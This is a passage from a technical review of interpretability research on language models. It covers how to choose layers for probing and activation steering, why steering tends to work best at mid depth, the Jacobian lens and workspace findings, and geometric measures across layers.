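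Choosing the ideal layer for each input raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer. The ideal layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because finding the ideal layer requires testing every layer on that input. To see how such gains arise, suppose one input has steerability slopes of 3 and 1 at two layers, and another has slopes of 1 and 3. Using the same layer for both inputs gives an average of 2, while choosing the better layer for each gives 3.

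Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. They report that it consistently outperformed a fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those used in training. Training the network still requires a sweep, because its labels come from testing every layer on every training example. With 400 training examples, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths, this takes about 77,000 short runs per behaviour for Llama. Choosing a fixed layer on the same examples would take as many runs, but that choice could use far fewer examples.

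Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a related method that chooses several layers for each input. W2S-Multi raised the average probability of the target answer from 78.9% to 81.3%, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4 and made the text slightly less fluent.

A method that chooses layers for each input can still depend on the model family. DoLa aims to improve factual accuracy by comparing the model's final prediction with the logit lens prediction from an earlier layer, which it chooses separately for each token. Da Silva and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in the first 7B Llama model, but lowered it from 44% to 39% in Qwen2-72B. In the models they examined, the correct and incorrect answers became more likely at the same layer, so comparing the final prediction with an earlier one did little to separate them.

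If the best layers for different inputs are spread across early, middle and late depths, the peak of the average depth profile may describe few individual inputs. A researcher with saved results for each input can plot how often each layer was best and how much the choice of layer mattered, since an input with a flat profile has no meaningful best layer.

### Using many layers at once

A probe can also read several layers together. Wu and Wei compared their single-layer probe with one that reads every layer at every token. In Qwen2.5-72B, this larger probe has 655,360 weights instead of 8,192 and needs many more labels. With 32 labels, the single-layer probe's AUROC was up to 0.28 higher. The larger probe first scored higher at 10,000 labels in the three biggest models and at about 32,000 in the others. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher in the smallest model but less than 0.005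 higher in the two largest.

The larger probe reads more tokens as well as more layers, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of extra layers. Roy and colleagues varied only the layers. Joining the activations from several layers raised AUROC by 0.3 to 0.8%, and averaging them lowered it by 1.2 to 2.1%. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so extra layers may add little new information when the signal is this weak.

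Steering at many layers can hurt performance. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026), intervening on selected neurons in all 36 layers of a model lowered its accuracy from 31.56% to 29.41%. Intervening only on the 21 layers that had each helped in validation raised accuracy to 32.92%, a gain of 1.36 points. The best single layer, layer 18, had gained 1.17 points in validation. That figure is probably inflated because layer 18 was picked for having the highest validation gain, but the other 20 layers do not seem to have added much.

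The results are just as uneven with mean difference vectors. Nguyen and colleagues used LayerNavigator to choose layers in a 3B Llama model, and the probability of the target answer was 73.8% with one layer, 81.4% with two and 75.1% with three. They added a vector at full strength at each layer, so the total steering strength grew with the number of layers. A fair test of whether several layers are better than one would keep the side effect on neutral text the same. The first vector also changes the activations that later layers receive, so layer scores from the unsteered model may no longer apply. Nguyen and colleagues tried recomputing the scores after each addition, with mixed results.

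These methods also make it harder to tell where an effect occurs. If the residual stream is nearly the same at layers 14 and 15, a probe can weight either layer, or split the weight between them, and produce almost the same output. Its weights are therefore poor evidence about which layer matters. With steering, a researcher can leave out one layer at a time, but if the layers are redundant, leaving out any one of them will make little difference. A researcher who wants both good performance and a claim about location also needs to run the single-layer sweep.

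### Deciding how much to test

For probing, a full sweep usually takes little enough compute that shortcuts are unnecessary. Choosing which layers to test is harder for steering. The run counts below are for one behaviour in a 48-layer model.

| Method | When it is enough | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed depth, plus one layer on each side | An earlier sweep used the same model family, behaviour, token position and scoring, and found a broad peak. The aim is an intervention that works, even if another layer might be slightly better | 9 (3 layers at 3 strengths) |
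| Score, plus a short local sweep | The model or behaviour is new, and the aim is a good setting for practical use | 72 (9 layers at 8 strengths) |
| Full sweep | The conclusion depends on where the effect is, compares models or behaviours, or says that no layer works | 384 (48 layers at 8 strengths) |

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) is a good model for the local sweep. It first tests every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 and finds the layer where the results differ most between the two. It then tests nine layers centred on that one, at eight nonzero strengths from −2 to 2, and picks the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. The first step would take 96 runs in a 48-layer model, but a score can replace it.

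Since none of the scores is very reliable, the local sweep should include a few layers far from the window, such as one at each quarter of the depth. If one of them does better than the layers in the window, the score was probably wrong about the region. If the best layer is at the edge of the window, the researcher should extend the window in that direction. When two scores disagree, as the agreement score and TopoSteer do in the toy example, testing around both top layers is safer.

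A coarse-to-fine search can often replace the full grid for locating a peak. It is less suitable for showing that steering fails, because a narrow peak could lie between the tested layers. Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer, so they could report that some models did not respond to steering at any of them. If they had tested only a depth borrowed from other work, the failure could have meant that they chose the wrong layer.

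## Why interventions often work best at mid depth

The usual explanation for a mid-depth peak is that an intervention has two requirements that favour opposite ends of the model. First, the concept must already have formed by the layer being changed. In the first few layers, positive and negative reviews may differ mainly in vocabulary, so a vector computed there would carry vocabulary more than sentiment. Second, enough layers must remain to act on the change. A vector added after the last block can only raise or lower the scores of individual tokens.

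### A simple formula for the peak

The two requirements can be written as a product, where x is the relative depth:

effect(x) = formation(x) × remaining use(x)

Let x be depth as a fraction of the whole model. If formation rises linearly from 0 to 1 and remaining use falls linearly from 1 to 0, the effect is x(1 − x), which peaks at half depth. For a concept that takes more processing to form, the effect might be x²(1 − x), which peaks at 2/3. For a behaviour that needs a lot of processing after the intervention, it might be x(1 − x)², which peaks at 1/3. In general, xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ peaks at a/(a + b).

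| Relative depth | x(1 − x) | x²(1 − x) | x(1 − x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 6% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 43% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 99% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 55% | 6% |

(Each figure is a share of that curve's maximum.)

These formulas are illustrative and not fitted to data. They usefully predict that different concepts should peak at different depths, but their curves are much too broad. The first curve, which is symmetrical, stays above half its maximum over 71% of the model, while we estimated only about a fifth to a quarter for truthfulness steering. Both exponents would have to be about 11 or higher to make the curve that narrow. If the explanation is right, formation and remaining use probably change over a few layers rather than gradually through the whole model.

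With the right pair of exponents, the formula can also fit any of the published peaks, which run from about 30 to 80% of the depth. Testing it properly requires measuring formation and remaining use separately, without looking at the steering results.

### When later layers stop using a token

The clearest evidence on remaining use comes from *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLaVA-Next 7B, which describes images. An encoder turns a picture into image tokens, which pass through the language model along with the text. Rajaram and colleagues computed mean difference vectors between pairs of object classes and added them at every image token, one layer at a time. For example, steering a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic.

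Steering weakened with depth, but Rajaram and colleagues compared layers at the same vector magnitude, so growth in the residual stream's norm could explain part of the decline. Their second experiment avoids this problem by setting the residual stream to zero at all image tokens in one layer. In early layers this ruined the descriptions, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. They conclude that attention has moved the image information to the text tokens by then. Probes could still identify the object from the image tokens at layers throughout the model, so the information remained readable there after the descriptions apparently no longer depended on it.

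The zeroing test scored only coherence, so a fluent description of the wrong object would have passed. Checking whether the descriptions still named the right object would show whether all the relevant information had moved.

### Why the useful layers depend on the token

A change at one token can reach other tokens only through attention. The effect of changing an earlier token therefore depends on how many of the remaining layers still attend to it, which can be far fewer than all of them. But at the last token, every remaining layer can matter, because the model predicts the next word from that token's residual stream.

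Suppose a 32-layer model computes the meaning of a noun by layer 10, and attention copies that meaning to the end of the prompt in layers 14 to 16. A vector added at the noun should work well from about layer 10 to layer 13 and do almost nothing after layer 16. The same concept could still be steerable at the last token at layer 20. A sweep that adds the vector at every token would mix these two layer patterns. Causal tracing results showed a similar split, with one peak at the subject's last token and another, in much later layers, at the end of the prompt.

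Shih and colleagues traced one such route in their hidden-state task after editing a written state at layer 12. In one version of the task, blocking a single attention link in layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect. Editing that token after layer 22 should therefore have almost no effect, even though several layers remain. In the other version, no single link accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and blocking a route of four links removed about 69%. We expect the effect of later edits to fade more gradually there.

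This could also explain some disagreements between studies. Researchers who steer every token of the reply as the model writes it are always steering the current last token, so their sweeps should tend to peak later than sweeps that steer only earlier parts of the prompt.

### How prompts build up a trait

Researchers can study formation by looking at how a model responds to an ordinary instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models write replies under instructions that brought out a trait, such as sycophancy. They then ran the same replies through the model without the instruction and subtracted the resulting activations from the original ones. The difference at a given layer is the instruction's accumulated effect up to that layer.

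They also measured each layer's local contribution by giving the layer the activations from the instructed run, but with those at the instruction's tokens replaced by activations from a run without the instruction. The change in the layer's output shows how much that layer adds by attending to the instruction directly.

They did this for three traits in three models and compared the results with the layers used to steer the same traits, most of which came from *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). In 8 of the 9 model-trait combinations, the steering layer was either the last layer with a high local contribution or the one after it. The accumulated effect also started to level off around that layer.

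We would expect this if how the trait forms across layers matters. A vector added at one layer has to replace everything the instruction would have contributed. Before the instruction's last large contribution, the vector can capture only part of the trait, and the prompt contains no instruction to supply the rest. After that point, moving to a later layer gains little and leaves fewer layers to act on the change.

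However, the match in 8 of 9 combinations is weaker evidence than it seems. The nine combinations appear to include Llama-3.2-3B, which Chen and colleagues did not test and for which Heyman and Vandeputte chose layer 16 themselves. The profiles were also very similar across the three traits within each model, so there may be only two or three independent observations. "High" also has no stated cutoff. It would be more convincing to set a cutoff first, use it to predict the best steering layer in a new model, and then run the sweep.

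### Predicting the peak from probes

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, turned the two requirements into a formula and tested it on three models that process text, audio and images. They steered the models towards emotions and used a classifier to score the emotion in the models' text. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they tested all 28 layers, setting the steering vector's length to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's norm. The effect was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27, and peaked at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness.

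Their formula is

effect(l) ∝ max(0, P(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

where P(l) is probe accuracy at layer l and L is the last layer. Steering needs a probe accuracy above θ and more than τ later layers. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model.

| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 | 20 | 20 |
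| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 | 15 | 16 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

The two successes are weak evidence, because each fit uses two adjustable numbers to match the position of one peak. The failure is more informative. In MiniCPM, the steering peak came after the probing peak. No choice of θ and τ can reproduce that, because neither part of the formula can be larger beyond the layer with the highest probe accuracy than at that layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third, model-specific factor is missing. The measured peak could also be mostly noise, since steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers together raised the score by only 0.022, with a confidence interval that included zero.

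Probe accuracy may also be a poor measure of formation because the probes used activations that had been rescaled and decorrelated. Assigning each example to the nearest class average was more than 90% accurate with those transformed activations but only 24 to 40% accurate with the original ones, compared with 20% for guessing. Steering vectors come from class averages, so a layer where probes are accurate may not give a good steering vector, even though Wang and colleagues first removed the two largest shared directions.

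They report that steering in the middle was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, but this compares four layers with one. For single layers, the effect was 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a ratio of about 7. They also call the steering region an architectural invariant because all three peaks fell between 48% and 74% of the depth, but three layers picked at random would fall within a range that narrow about 17% of the time.

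### Unequal strength and poor vectors

A mid-depth peak can also come from the way researchers set the steering strength. *PERSONA* (2026) tested personality vectors at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Qwen2.5-7B, all with a coefficient of 1.0. Layer 20 had the highest average score and was best for 8 of 10 traits. Because the paper used only one coefficient, we can't tell whether layer 20 is a better place to steer or whether a strength of 1.0 just suited that layer best.

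Repeating the sweep at several strengths, with side effects matched across layers, can test whether unequal strength explains a peak by showing whether the peak stays in place. Unequal strength is unlikely to explain every peak, because the emotion vectors in Qwen2.5-Omni were scaled to the local norm and still worked best in layers well away from both ends. Truthfulness steering also collapsed in late layers where its side effects were larger.

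The vectors may also be worse at some layers. This explanation overlaps with formation but has a different remedy. If early steering fails only because early vectors are poor, a good vector from a later layer should work when researchers translate it into the early layer's coordinates and add it there. If it still fails, the model probably has to form the concept itself before the intervention can work. The two-way grid described for concept injection would distinguish these cases because it varies the source layer and the injection layer separately. Wang and colleagues' sweep can't distinguish them because it used a new vector at every layer.

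The same problem affects explanations of why steering is less effective in late layers. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) steered the reasoning of four Qwen3 models and found the best layers at about 70, 60, 70 and 80% of the depth, in order of model size. It suggests that later steering was less effective because too few layers remained. But linear separability was also strongest in about the same region, so better steering vectors there may explain the result instead.

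### Compensation by later layers

Later layers may also undo an intervention by writing vectors that point against it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that this kind of reversal is common even without an intervention. They compared what each layer added to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one.

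The correction was stronger when the previous layer's output was larger. It cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering needs such large vectors.

Compensation alone cannot explain a mid-depth peak. The reversals were most pronounced in the first two thirds of the layers, and a vector added early passes through more of the later layers. Both would weaken early steering and favour late layers. To explain why steering also fails near the end, we still need the idea that later layers have to use the change.

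In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated how happy or sad they were. Steering one layer with a probe's weights produced a change that probes detected at that layer, but the change vanished within a few layers and the ratings did not move. When layers 7 to 14 were steered together, the effect reached the output. However, steering with a mean difference vector worked at a single layer, so later layers do not compensate for every one-layer intervention.

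It is also possible that no layer actively removed the probe vector. Probes at later layers read different directions, so a change can become invisible to them while remaining in the stream. A direct check is to run the same text with and without steering and measure how much of the added vector v is left at each later layer m:

remaining share(m) = (h_steered(m) − h(m)) · v / ‖v‖²

This share equals 1 immediately after the intervention. A fall towards 0 means later layers are cancelling the vector. If the share stays near 1 but the behaviour doesn't change, later layers are probably not using that direction.

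Without such a check, a failed intervention is weak evidence of compensation. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found no effect from steering SAE features at one layer and suggests that later layers compensated, but steering in the wrong direction or too weakly could produce the same result. *CircuitSteer* adds vectors at several successive layers to stop the residual stream from returning to its original trajectory. To show that this works by preventing compensation, researchers would need to compare it with single-layer steering that has equal side effects.

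The layers after an intervention can also make it work better. Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B and compared the resulting activations with those produced by an instruction. At layer 16, the steered activations were further from the instructed ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers they were closer, and by layer 26 the effect of steering had begun to vary across tokens in a similar way to the effect of the instruction. The model had apparently turned the constant vector into something closer to its normal response. This is a good reason to leave some layers after the intervention, although McKenzie and colleagues suggest that extra layers also give the model more opportunity to resist steering.

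### Looking mainly in the middle

Some of the evidence for intervening at mid depth reflects where researchers chose to look. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered at layer 40 so that the remaining half of the network could act on the vector. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) looked for SAE features that could recover facts a model had lost access to during fine-tuning. They read activations and intervened only at the middle layer, citing earlier work that had located factual recall there. The best single feature raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, but this doesn't show that the middle layer was better than any other.

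Sweeps of every layer are stronger evidence, and in the Qwen2.5-Omni sweep the effect did peak away from both ends. Researchers' choices about which behaviours to publish could still bias the evidence. Robertson and colleagues found that the effective region depends strongly on the concept, and that testing at a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another layer. In a fair test, researchers would choose the behaviours in advance, sweep all layers for each, and publish every profile, including the flat ones.

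In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) used gradients to estimate how much individual examples contribute to a concept through the MLP weights of each layer. These influence scores, which don't depend on successful steering, were concentrated in the middle layers. In a separate comparison, leaving the first and last layers out of an all-layer intervention weakened steering but better preserved fluency and general knowledge. The outer layers therefore contributed to steering but had relatively large side effects. Dixon and colleagues suspect that steering there disrupts how the model processes its input and selects its output tokens, but they have not tested this.

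### Peaks that come early

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that steering works best in early-to-middle layers. They tested mean difference vectors for refusal at every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models. The effect peaked about 40% of the way through each model, at roughly layers 13, 16 and 32 respectively.

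This fits the two-factor explanation if refusal forms fairly early and needs many later layers to affect the answer. The test used multiple-choice questions, so the model still had to connect the tendency to refuse with the matching answer. Truthfulness steering, which was also tested by comparing whole answers, peaked at a similar depth. But unequal steering strength across layers could contribute to the early peak, because Ali and colleagues based the vectors' length on the differences between activations rather than on the size of the residual stream. A sweep that matched side effects across layers would show whether the early peak remains.

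They also found that steering had less effect in larger models, and suspect that the additional downstream computation drowns out the vector. This explanation doesn't fit the layer counts very well. Their fitted curve gives a peak effect of 0.21 for the 7B model (32 layers), 0.09 for the 13B model (40 layers) and 0.08 for the 70B model (80 layers). The effect more than halved with eight extra layers, then hardly changed when the number of layers doubled. Another difference between the models, such as their width or training, may matter more.

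### Properties that steer best late

Interventions on concepts closely tied to particular output words can work best near the end of the model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested 100 SAE features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They amplified each feature after the words "In my experience," and measured whether the tokens that the logit lens associates with it became more likely. This output score was near zero in the first half of the layers and much higher in the last third. For example, amplifying one feature at layer 22 of the 2B model made the model write about hair.

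The amount of processing needed after the intervention explains this well. Making "hair" more likely takes little further processing, so the intervention can come late. The same reasoning applies to sentiment steering in Qwen, where the steering was scored on the next word and worked best at the deepest layer tested. Late interventions may also score better partly because the logit lens, which is used for scoring, is usually more reliable in later layers.

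The results change when the goal is to steer a whole answer. AxBench, a steering benchmark, scores answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the prompt and how well they express the intended concept. Arad and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31 of 42, and compared their results with the score AxBench reported for mean difference vectors.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
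|---|---|---|
| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Unfiltered features worked better at the later layer, but the most strictly filtered ones worked better at the middle layer. This suggests that the middle layer looked worse at first because many of its features were poor steering directions. The comparison covers only two layers, and AxBench draws its concepts from the features of the layer being tested, so one layer's concepts may also be easier to steer than the other's. If the goal is to change whole answers, the middle layers are still worth testing with a carefully chosen direction before concluding that late steering is better.

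## What changes inside the model between early, middle and late layers

If the effects of interventions peak at mid depth because concepts have formed there and later layers still use them, layers at different depths should also differ when nobody is steering the model. Researchers have looked for these differences by reading concepts out of the residual stream, measuring its geometry and removing layers. Most of this work separates the first and last few layers from the rest. Researchers agree much less about where the middle begins, or whether it is a single range.

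### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, makes the most detailed case for a distinct middle range. It introduces the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first translates a middle layer's coordinates into the last layer's, using the average effect that a small change at layer l has on the end of the model:

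J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and h_final(t′) is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives the change in each number of the final vector per unit change in each number at layer l. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text. The lens then reads a state h as

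lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l)h))

where W is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual final rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result is the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates a model's general tendency to say a word from how one prompt uses it. Including later tokens matters because a model often retrieves information before outputting it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves basketball at "Jordan", where "basketball" is an unlikely next word. The review attributes most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens.

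In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. So some layers held content that was neither the current word nor the next one.

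### Where the workspace begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues call the layers with such content a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which separate brain processes share information through a common workspace. They take no position on whether models have experiences. They compared the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several measures to locate its workspace.

| Measure | First third | Middle | Last few layers |
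|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of lens vectors between layers | One block | A long second block | A small third block |
| Peakedness of the readout | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby tokens | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Agreement with the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| MLP amplification of lens vectors | About 1 | Rises to about 10 | Falls |

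A lens vector is the direction in the residual stream that the lens associates with one token. For the first measure, the researchers calculated the similarity between every pair of lens vectors at each layer, then compared these patterns between layers. Peakedness is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. Persistence is how often nearby tokens have the same top word, compared with shuffled positions. For amplification, the researchers fed a lens vector of length 1 into the next layer's MLP and divided the length of the output by the typical output length for a random direction.

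By these measures, the workspace spans about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, give or take the 4-point gap between sampled layers. In this range, around 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, but they account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

The measures all use J(l), so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If the lens works badly in early layers, every measure will change at the depth where the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these measures whether early layers lack such content or the lens fails to find it.

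Some of the tenfold amplification is to be expected, because a direction gets a large lens vector if changing it has a large average effect on the final layer, and the next MLP is part of the route to that layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites work showing that the lens favours directions whose perturbations grow across layers. For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues measured a gain of about 1 throughout for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to the stream. They also found the strongest amplification among the SAE features most aligned with the lens vectors, but they used the lens to choose those features.

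The R-lens, a modified version of the Jacobian lens, may help separate the two explanations. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that the Jacobian lens has a structural problem in early layers, because errors accumulate as the gradient passes back through the model. The R-lens leaves the forward pass unchanged but changes the rules for the backward pass. *U-Space* (2026) describes it as reading earlier layers more cleanly. If the R-lens consistently finds meaningful content well before 38% depth, part of the apparent boundary is an artifact of the Jacobian lens.

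### Mixing two countries in one token

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that does not need the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

At α = 0 the model receives country B, and at α = 1 it receives country A. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and recorded the residual stream at the mixed token. At each layer, they measured how far the stream had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

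share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α, so a 60% mixture gave a share of around 0.6. From about 38% of the depth, the share was usually close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some value of α, apparently because the model now represented only one country. The switch stayed about as sharp in all later layers.

This is the best evidence that the boundary near 38% is real, because it uses only the activations. However, it covers only one kind of concept at one token position. In GPT-2 XL, the causal tracing effect for facts peaked at 31% depth at the subject's last token. The transition near 38% could therefore mark where the model determines which country a word names, and other kinds of content could be determined earlier or later. Repeating the test with emotions, or with two readings of a whole sentence, would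 show whether they share this boundary.

### Replications and borrowed ranges

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduces the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B and concludes that models store intermediate results in a shared space. It is more cautious about the detailed structure, including the layer ranges, which might have other explanations or fail to generalise between models. It gives weight to a check in which Gurnee and colleagues repeated some interventions on multi-step arithmetic using mean difference vectors. These vectors worked in the same bands of layers as the lens vectors, so the lens alone is unlikely to explain the bands.

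An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Next-token recovery is not a very fair test, since Gurnee and colleagues report next-token agreement near zero in early layers. But the lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which it should be good at. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about Claude. It is still a good reason to check the lens on each new model before using it to define a middle range.

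Other researchers have used the same range. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) maps 38 to 92% onto the 63 lens layers of a different model. *U-Space* reads three models at two thirds of their depth, partly because of the Anthropic results. Both papers chose their layers in advance, which avoids selection bias, but the range could still be wrong for those models. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to several families of vision-language models and found similar functions across families but differences in internal organisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the range among the limitations of the lens, which is safer than treating it as a general property of transformers.

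### Three groups of layers in Gemma

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division with a different method. The study looked at SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 20% of tokens. At each layer these features span a subspace of the residual stream, and the angle between two subspaces shows how much they overlap, from 0° (the directions coincide) to 90° (they are unrelated).

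Layers 0 to 4, layers 10 to 22, and the last few of the model's 26 layers formed three groups. The middle group runs from 38 to 85% of the depth, close to the workspace range. Frequently active features also changed with depth. Before layer 10, many tracked the position within a sentence or paragraph. In the middle group, some stayed active over long stretches of text and seemed to track the current topic. At the final layer, a new kind promoted words starting with a particular letter.

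The match at 38% may be partly coincidence, because the change is gradual. Layers 5 to 9 belong to neither neighbouring group, so a reader could place the boundary anywhere among them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also explain fewer than half of these features. Still, their subspaces don't depend on the Jacobian lens, so a fault in the lens cannot explain why the early, middle and late layers differ here.

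### Intrinsic dimension and entropy

Geometric studies measure the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe where they lie. This can be far smaller than the number of entries in each activation vector. For example, a curled sheet of paper lies in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two coordinates can locate any point on it. One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count a point's neighbours within some radius, then double the radius and count again. In d dimensions, the count grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ, so a fourfold increase means d = 2 and an eightfold increase means d = 3.

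Valeriani and colleagues (2023) and Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that intrinsic dimension peaks at intermediate depth in transformers. Cheng and colleagues call this range a high-dimensional abstraction phase. The peak may mean that the model has computed many separate properties of the text by then and later discards those it doesn't need to predict the next token. Intrinsic dimension alone can't establish this, because it only counts coordinates and doesn't show what they encode or whether later layers use them.

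Entropy, in this context, measures how evenly the variation among a prompt's tokens is spread across directions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, H is log 4, and exp(H), the effective number of directions, is 4. If one direction has 97% and three have 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.2. In many models, entropy falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the output.

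Dimension can be high at a depth where entropy is low, partly because studies of intrinsic dimension usually compare many texts, while prompt entropy compares tokens within one text. A few very long vectors can also make entropy low. Suppose 99 tokens have unrelated vectors of length 1 and one token has a vector of length 300. The long vector has 99.9% of the total squared length, so the effective number of directions is about 1, however varied the other 99 are.

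Such vectors occur in real models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the first token's vector reaches about 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.5 times in OLMo-2-7B. The paper also cites work that traces the entropy dip and these extreme vectors to the same mechanism. Low entropy in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect one unusual token, unless researchers rescale the vectors before measuring it.

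### Weak semantic performance at mid depth

Skean and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers often provide better features for other tasks than the last layer, and they associate the best layers with the low-entropy range. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite at that depth.

One study tested whether a layer's activations reflect meaning or wording. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reused most of its words but meant something else. For "The dog chased the cat", the distractor could be "The cat chased the dog". A layer passed if its activations for the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to its activations for the distractor. The models included Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings.

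Confusion between wording and meaning appeared at every depth and was worst around the middle. Rizwan and colleagues also ran standard embedding benchmarks on every layer. Classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved from the early layers, worsened or stagnated at about 40 to 60% of the depth, and recovered later. Clustering and reranking did not show this pattern. Probes for the identity of the current token were also least accurate around mid depth, so the middle layers had lost some information about wording without a matching gain in information about meaning.

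The two studies agree that the final layer is often not the best. Rizwan and colleagues usually found the highest scores in the last few layers, but not always in the final one. The studies disagree about whether features are strongest where entropy is lowest. Low entropy probably does not cause the dip, because an embedding model with a different form of attention had a similar dip while its entropy stayed roughly constant.

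The weak range at 40 to 60% lies entirely inside Claude's workspace range. The two findings may be compatible, because the lens vectors account for at most a tenth of the variation. Suppose a tenth of each vector's squared length encodes meaning and the rest encodes wording and other details. Two sentences with the same meaning but unrelated wording would have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and two with the same wording but unrelated meanings would have 0.9. An intervention could still change the meaning, but distances between whole vectors would mostly reflect wording.

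This cannot be the full explanation, because scores also dipped on the benchmarks that train a linear classifier, which could learn to ignore irrelevant directions. The models also differ from Claude, and a sentence embedding combines or selects tokens, which may lose information stored at particular words. Steering can still work well where the overall geometry is poor. Truthfulness steering in Gemma-3-12B worked best at 44% of the depth, inside the weak range, although the mean difference was a poor classifier there.

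### Removing and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and found that these changes did little harm in the middle of the model but much more at the start. They propose four stages of inference, in which the first layers combine tokens into words and names, the next build up features of the text, later ones assemble predictions, and the last sharpen the choice of the next token. The boundaries are approximate, and two of the stages fall in what other studies would call the middle layers.

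The residual stream helps to explain why swapping does little damage. If two neighbouring layers compute updates f and g, the normal and swapped results are

normal: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

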